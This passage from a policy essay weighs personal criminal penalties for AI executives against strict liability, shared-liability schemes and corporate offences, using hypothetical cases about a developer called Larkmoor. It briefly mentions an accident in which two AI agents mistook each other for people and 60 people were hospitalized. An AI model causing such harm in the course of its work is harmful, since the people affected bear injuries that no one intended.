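John Braithwaite, a criminologist whose ideas informed the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, praised its thoroughness in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) but saw limits in most of the tests it combined. 3ie, which appraises evaluations of public policy, gives the review a confidence rating of "low", but rates a longer review by much the same team "high" (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*). None of this research concerned AI developers, whose executives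 stand to gain far more from a risky decision than most managers do.

Tsetis says that personal risk made him want to hear about problems early. But it can also discourage executives from learning about them. If the law punishes executives only for what they know, they have the same reason to avoid bad news as someone who certifies only that a report is true. A reasonable-steps standard removes most of that reason, because failing to ask would itself breach the standard. The choice of standard may therefore matter more than the length of the prison sentence.

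### Side effects and replies

**Insurance.** Executives have little reason to fear a penalty that their company or its insurer pays, as often happens. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max aircraft killed 346 people, the company's directors settled a *Caremark* lawsuit for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid. Bloomberg Government's lawyers advise executives to check that their own policies cover oversight claims. But a legislature can forbid such payments for fines, as British financial regulators do, and executives must serve any prison sentence themselves. Insurers may also demand better controls before they sell a policy.

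Companies may make a subordinate the scapegoat. At Sullivan's sentencing, the judge questioned why prosecutors had not charged Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, who had known about the payment. A rule like the one in *Park* makes scapegoating harder because it bases liability on who had authority over the problem rather than who handled it last. The rule works only if prosecutors can tell who had that authority, which requires a written record made before the incident.

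One objection to personal penalties is that if a report can send its author to prison, lawyers will strip it of anything useful. This problem matters most for annual compliance reports, and severe penalties make it worse. American aviation has a partial solution: pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually escape a penalty, and the authorities learn about mistakes they would otherwise miss. A legislature could similarly protect executives who promptly disclose a breach, and keep personal penalties for those who hide one or who broke the rule on purpose. Some companies would then disclose breaches only when they expected to be caught, but they would still disclose more than they do now.

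Personal penalties may lead careful people to refuse jobs that could land them in court, leaving those jobs to reckless people. The danger is greatest for safety and security officers, who are close to every failure and often lack the power to prevent it. A legislature could limit liability to the few executives who can stop a release, all of whom are well paid for the risk. Officers who objected in writing should be safe from penalties. The possible loss of good staff is still a good reason to avoid liability without fault, because even an excellent safety officer could not protect themselves from it by doing the job well.

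After a disaster, the warning signs look obvious. In the L-7 accident, a jury would hear that two AI agents mistook each other for people and wonder how anyone could have missed it. In banking or food safety, courts can draw on decades of practice to decide what was reasonable. Frontier AI has a much shorter record, and experts disagree about which tests matter. Penalizing executives for defying a specific order, as Britain does in online safety, could avoid this problem because they couldn't blame unsettled science. Tying penalties to the developer's own promises would also help, but it would give developers another reason to promise less.

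Prosecutors bring few of these cases. Slabe concedes that offences like the one he proposes rarely lead to convictions, but says the purpose is to change practice. However, the same expected-value calculation that makes small company fines ineffective applies here. A one-in-a-thousand chance of five years in prison averages out to less than two days, while a one-in-five chance of losing a $10 million bonus averages out to $2 million. Prison may frighten people more than its average suggests, because it also ruins reputations and families. Even so, a modest penalty that a regulator uses regularly would probably deter executives more than a severe one that nobody expects to face.

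### Three rival approaches

Several writers would hold companies responsible instead of executives. The simplest approach is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the law on tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took precautions. Slabe credits the legal scholar Gabriel Weil with the argument that frontier AI belongs in the same class.

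Two bills would make it easier to sue AI companies, whether or not they impose strict liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

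Strict liability would help the 60 people hospitalized by L-7 much more than personal penalties would. They could recover their costs without proving that Larkmoor should have foreseen the accident, whereas a personal penalty would pay them nothing, and there might be nobody to punish. Strict liability would be less useful than personal penalties in the case of L-4, which Larkmoor released without its biological-weapons evaluation, because nobody was hurt and so nobody could sue.

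Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI, presumably because a developer can't supervise a model that anyone may download and alter. He adds that it could push AI companies into their customers' businesses. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see deeper limits to relying on lawsuits. Victims may not be able to show which model harmed them, cases take years, most settle before a judge can clarify the law, and no company can pay for the largest disasters. The three scholars think lawsuits are a useful supplement to regulation but would choose regulation if they could have only one.

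Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other developers would pay the rest in proportion to how risky each was. Suppose a disaster cost $500 billion and the company responsible could pay $200 billion. Three rivals that accounted for 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining risk would then owe $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion. Victims would receive more compensation, and developers would have a strong reason to monitor one another, which they are better equipped to do than most regulators.

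A developer might take more risks if it knew that rivals would share the bill. Friedman would usually require it to exhaust its own money first, much as state insurance funds pay only after an insurer fails. A harder problem is that a careful company has little power over a reckless one. It can't inspect a rival's models without an agreement, and an agreement among the leading developers could easily become a cartel. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting genuine safety work from competition law. The scheme also takes effect only after a court has found someone liable.

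Petrin's case for company-centred accountability starts from the difficulty of finding a guilty person. As AI systems act more independently, they may cause harm that no human knew about or intended, and a law that begins with individual fault will then fail. Some American courts already judge a company by combining the knowledge and actions of many employees. Petrin expects the law to move further in this direction, until managers' personal fault plays only a marginal role.

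Slabe proposes a similar new crime, for which the company would be prosecuted, although his proposal often appears alongside calls to jail executives. The prosecution would have to show that the company had developed and deployed an AI system that caused serious harm, with internal use counting as deployment. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe borrows this structure from Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, and puts the burden of proving precautions on the company because it has the evidence. A court could put a convicted developer on probation and order it to build a safety programme under supervision.

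Larkmoor might well escape conviction over L-7, because it had run every test anyone had thought of. It would be less likely to escape if its chief executive had read an engineer's warning months earlier and suppressed it. Under any of the company-centred approaches, Larkmoor's shareholders would then bear the penalty for that choice, while the chief executive could keep the bonus, resign, and run another developer the following year.
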